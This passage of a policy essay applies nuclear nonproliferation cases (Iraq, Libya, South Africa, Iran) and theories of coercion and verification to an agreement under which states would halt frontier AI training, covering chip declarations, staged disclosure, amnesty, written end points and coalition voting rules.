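(d − c) × P > S

Suppose d = 0.9, c = 0.5, P = 100 and S = 30. The left side is 40, which is above S, so the state complies. The coalition then doubles the punishment to 200 by recruiting a member that wants the state's government overthrown. The state concludes that this member will punish it whatever it does, and c rises to 0.8. The left side falls to 20, which is below S, so the state refuses even though the threatened punishment is harsher.

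Pauly gives three reasons why c may be high. First, the coalition may have tied several demands to the same punishment, so meeting one brings no relief. South Africa's leaders, for example, expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about their bombs. Second, one member of the coalition may keep up the pressure when the others stop. Third, a confession may reveal something that makes the coalition angrier, the "cheater's dilemma" that Iraq faced.

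His remedies are to attach a separate punishment to each demand, to keep hostile members from controlling the outcome, and to show the target what the coalition already knows, so that the target has less to fear from admitting it. During the negotiations for the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran and the United States separated sanctions over the nuclear program from those imposed for other reasons.

The evidence for this theory is suggestive. Pauly counts 21 attempts to force a state to limit a nuclear program and finds that 15 won some concession, but he includes partial and temporary concessions and says that the success rate does not itself test his argument. In 2003 Iran scaled back its weapons work under the threat of force although nobody had tried to reassure it, so a frightening enough threat can win a concession without much assurance. But Iran's concession was only partial and the rest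 of its program became harder to see, an outcome that would be useless to a coalition that needed a complete declaration.

Demands over AI already show signs of becoming entangled. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in foreign data centres. The Straits Times reports that Bessent argued American laboratories must keep their lead to defend against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If Washington asked Beijing to end frontier training, Beijing could reasonably expect these restrictions to continue even after it complied.

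A state that seeks to join a project voluntarily faces a problem similar to that of a state yielding to a threat, although Pauly's theory doesn't cover rewards. If it shipped its chips abroad and then failed to gain admission, it would have neither a national program nor a share in the joint one.

Assurance also affects how much the coalition can infer from silence. In the Libyan example, a cheating state would volunteer an important secret with a probability of 20% and an honest one with a probability of 80%. If the state trusts the terms, silence therefore multiplies the odds of cheating by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If fear of punishment lowered the honest state's probability to 30%, the multiplier would fall to 0.8/0.7, or about 1.1, and the coalition would learn almost nothing from silence. A few cheating states might also disclose more under better terms, which would weaken the effect, but they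 have less reason to.

One of Pauly's remedies can undermine the evidence. American and British officials showed Libya intelligence that reassured Gaddafi a confession would tell them little, but this also made the confession weaker evidence of honesty. A coalition could show the state part of what it knew, hold back the rest to test the state's honesty, and promise in writing not to punish new admissions.

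### Transparency and security

Inspections can expose a state to its enemies even if every member of the coalition keeps its promises. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, no agreement is possible, even though both would prefer one to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, in great-power competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

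For AI, the conflict between verification and security begins with the declaration. Inspectors need a list of every large data centre, with its power supply and chip count, but a hostile air force or hacking unit would want the same list. The US-China incident channel has a mild form of this problem. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information.

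The trade-off makes removing the chips more attractive than converting the site. Inspectors can match serial numbers on departing chips without learning what the chips computed, but they or their instruments need access to a converted site for as long as it runs. A state with secret military models might therefore find it safer to give up a data centre than to open it. Connection limits and network fingerprinting are intermediate options because they reveal little about content. They make an agreement possible in some cases where full access would not, but they leave gaps in verification.

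A coalition can also agree to see the state's declaration in stages. The state could deposit the full declaration in encrypted form at the outset, with a hash that prevents undetected changes, and open it site by site as the coalition delivered what it had promised. Inspectors would lose some time, but the state would not have to hand over a complete list of targets on the first day. This arrangement is an inference from methods that exist separately, and no government is known to have combined them this way.

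### An end point in writing

Paragraph 22 of Security Council Resolution 687 provided for lifting the sanctions on Iraq once the council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. According to Pauly, council members interpreted this differently, with the United States and Britain wanting complete disarmament verified first, while France and Russia were willing to reward partial compliance with partial relief. In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, hoping this would end the sanctions at once, but they remained in place. When inspectors returned to questions about missiles early in 1995, Saddam complained to his advisers that "when we close this file, then start looking for its key", it had never been closed.

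He had lied to the inspectors for years, and they had good reason to go back, but his complaint still identifies a defect in the terms, which never specified what would close a question or what could reopen it. Sanctions also continued by default, so a single permanent member of the council could keep them in place with its veto. If they had expired unless members voted to renew them, those who wanted to continue would have had to persuade enough other members each time.

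An AI agreement could define the end point in numbers. The state might have to account for 99% of the chips that makers' records show, answer every question filed within the first year, and leave no open question large enough to matter. The last condition could be measured by how long the missing chips would take to complete a frontier run. On the earlier figures, a run the size of Astra's takes about 30 million chip-days on H100s, so 500 missing chips would need more than 160 years, and the coalition could record the gap and move on. But fifty such gaps would total 25,000 chips, which could finish the run in a little over three years, so inspectors would have to add up the gaps before dismissing any.

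The right limit depends on what the coalition fears. The same 500 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two months, so the gap would be serious under the strictest draft treaty. If the coalition leaves its limit vague, it cannot tell a minor discrepancy from a major one, and any member that wants to delay can treat every discrepancy as major.

The terms should allow a closed question to be reopened on new evidence, because Libya's omissions came to light only years later. Requiring that evidence to be a document, a witness or a measurement that the inspectorate did not have before would protect the state from having to answer the same suspicion repeatedly.

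### Benefits and amnesty

Libya's case illustrates the risk of paying the largest reward too early. Holding everything back until the end has a different drawback, since the state must give up its program while it has nothing but a promise. The usual answer is to exchange in stages. One possible sequence for a joint project, again an inference, would be:

| What the state has done | What it receives | What would justify taking it back |
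|---|---|---|
| Stopped large runs and declared its chips | Use of the project's models through a remote service | A false count of chips |
| Moved its chips into neutral custody and opened its sites | Payment for the chips, and places for its researchers on less sensitive work | Refusing access |
| Met the written end point | Full membership, a vote and access to research | Evidence of hidden training |

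Reversible benefits reassure the coalition, but they reassure the applicant only if the agreement lists the grounds for reversal and rules out any others. In August 2023 Iran agreed to release five American detainees, and the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue, which went to Qatar for supervised use. Iran released the prisoners in September. After Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, Washington pressed Qatar to freeze the money again before Iran had used any of it. A government watching this would learn that benefits can be withdrawn for reasons outside the agreement.

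Neutral custody can also protect the applicant, because the custodian would return the chips if the coalition broke its word. That promise makes the chips easier to give up, but it also shortens reconstitution time to however long the return takes. The coalition could accept this for a year or two, until the applicant became a full member, and then destroy the chips or use them in the joint project.

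Governments that the state has deceived will be reluctant to offer amnesty, but without amnesty the state's best course may be to maintain an old lie. The coalition could give the state, say, six months to correct its declaration without penalty. After that, anything it had knowingly left out would count as a violation. The amnesty would cover past concealment, but not a program that was still running. It should also cover individuals, because officials who hid chips or files from their superiors will not come forward if confessing means prison.

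A state might confess to old offences under the amnesty to distract attention from a current one, as Libya may have done when it revealed its bombs but kept some of its mustard agent. So inspectors would have to treat a confession as a lead and ask who paid for the hidden work, who took part and where the equipment went.

### Who judges, and what if they disagree?

An inspectorate can report what it found and how sure it is, but governments should set the threshold for acceptance. Separating these roles protects the inspectors, whose credibility relies on their integrity, according to Kelley's last lesson. A coalition that asked them to declare a state "disarmed" would be seeking a political judgment and would have reason to pressure them.

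The voting rule can matter more than the evidence. Suppose the coalition has ten members, and each has an independent 10% chance of opposing the applicant for reasons of its own, such as a border dispute or an election. If admission requires unanimity, an honest state with perfect evidence has a 35% chance of getting in. If it takes three objections to block admission, the chance rises to 93%. But under the looser rule, two members with sound intelligence against the applicant could be outvoted.

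The coalition could require an objector to give the inspectorate something to check. A member that suspected a warehouse would name it, perhaps along with several decoys to protect its source, and the inspectors would include it in their ordinary visits. If they found nothing within a set time, the objection would lapse unless the member produced something new. A member that refused to name anything could still vote against admission but could not hold up the process.

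Some governments would remain unconvinced. Pauly quotes a former American official who recalled that Congress would have fiercely opposed any drastic loosening of sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s. The United States also withdrew in 2018 from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. An applicant should therefore prefer benefits from the joint project itself to those that depend on each member's domestic law. No voting rule can stop a powerful member from leaving the coalition and applying pressure on its own.

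### Three views of what acceptance takes

People who think layered evidence can suffice have a good precedent in South Africa's nuclear disarmament. Most of the weapons papers were gone and the uranium accounts never balanced exactly, but different kinds of evidence agreed. Hiding something as large as a frontier AI program means deceiving chip makers, power companies, satellite analysts, auditors and thousands of employees at once, and each additional source of evidence gives the cheating state another chance to make a mistake. An honest state has the advantage that it can answer questions nobody anticipated. If coalition members' own models are also improving, a program small enough to escape detection soon falls behind.

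Those who insist on lasting control of the hardware reply that evidence about the past can't settle the coalition's worries about the future. Researchers remember their methods, weights fit on a drive, and a data centre that serves customers can switch to generating training data the same day. Even an honest state could change its mind after an election. Only a lack of chips would stop it then, so the coalition has to keep the chips out of reach or under constant watch for as long as the agreement lasts. But control over another country's computing is itself a means of coercion, which aggravates the assurance dilemma. It also works best against states that import their chips, and China is trying to build its own supply, though Bessent thinks it is probably many years behind.

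The political view rests on the fact that governments treated South Africa, Libya and Iraq differently for reasons beyond what inspectors found. It holds that each state's treatment depended on whether powerful governments wanted good relations with it, and that they used the evidence to justify what they had already decided. The view explains Iraq in 2003 well. It is less convincing about Libya, whose standing in Washington improved in steps as it gave up its equipment, or about South Africa, whose government was friendly but would probably have lost much of its goodwill if it had refused inspectors access to its uranium records.

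These views make different predictions, and a coalition could test some of them before any state applied. In the exercise suggested earlier, members would hide chips for the inspectorate to find. The neutral observer needs fewer than one in 20 hidden programs to escape detection. To show that with 95% confidence, the inspectorate would have to succeed about 59 times without a failure. The skeptic needs fewer than one in 180 to escape, which would take about 540 successes in a row, and nobody will run that many exercises. If removing the state's chips raised the skeptic's threshold to 0.2, about 134 would be enough, though that is still a lot. These figures suggest that layered evidence could persuade a neutral government, while a deeply suspicious one would also need control of the hardware.

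Whether controlling hardware is enough depends on how much computing power a dangerous model will require. If better algorithms reduce that to a few hundred chips, a state could train one on chips that nobody can find, and hardware control would work no better than other proposals. Measuring how quickly the requirement is falling would show how long hardware control could remain effective.

The political view is the easiest to test. Before inspections begin, each member could deposit a sealed statement of the findings that would lead it to vote for admission. If inspectors report those findings and the members vote as they said they would, the decision was based on evidence. If a member cannot name any finding that would satisfy it, the applicant learns, before any chips leave the country, that the member's objection is not about verification.
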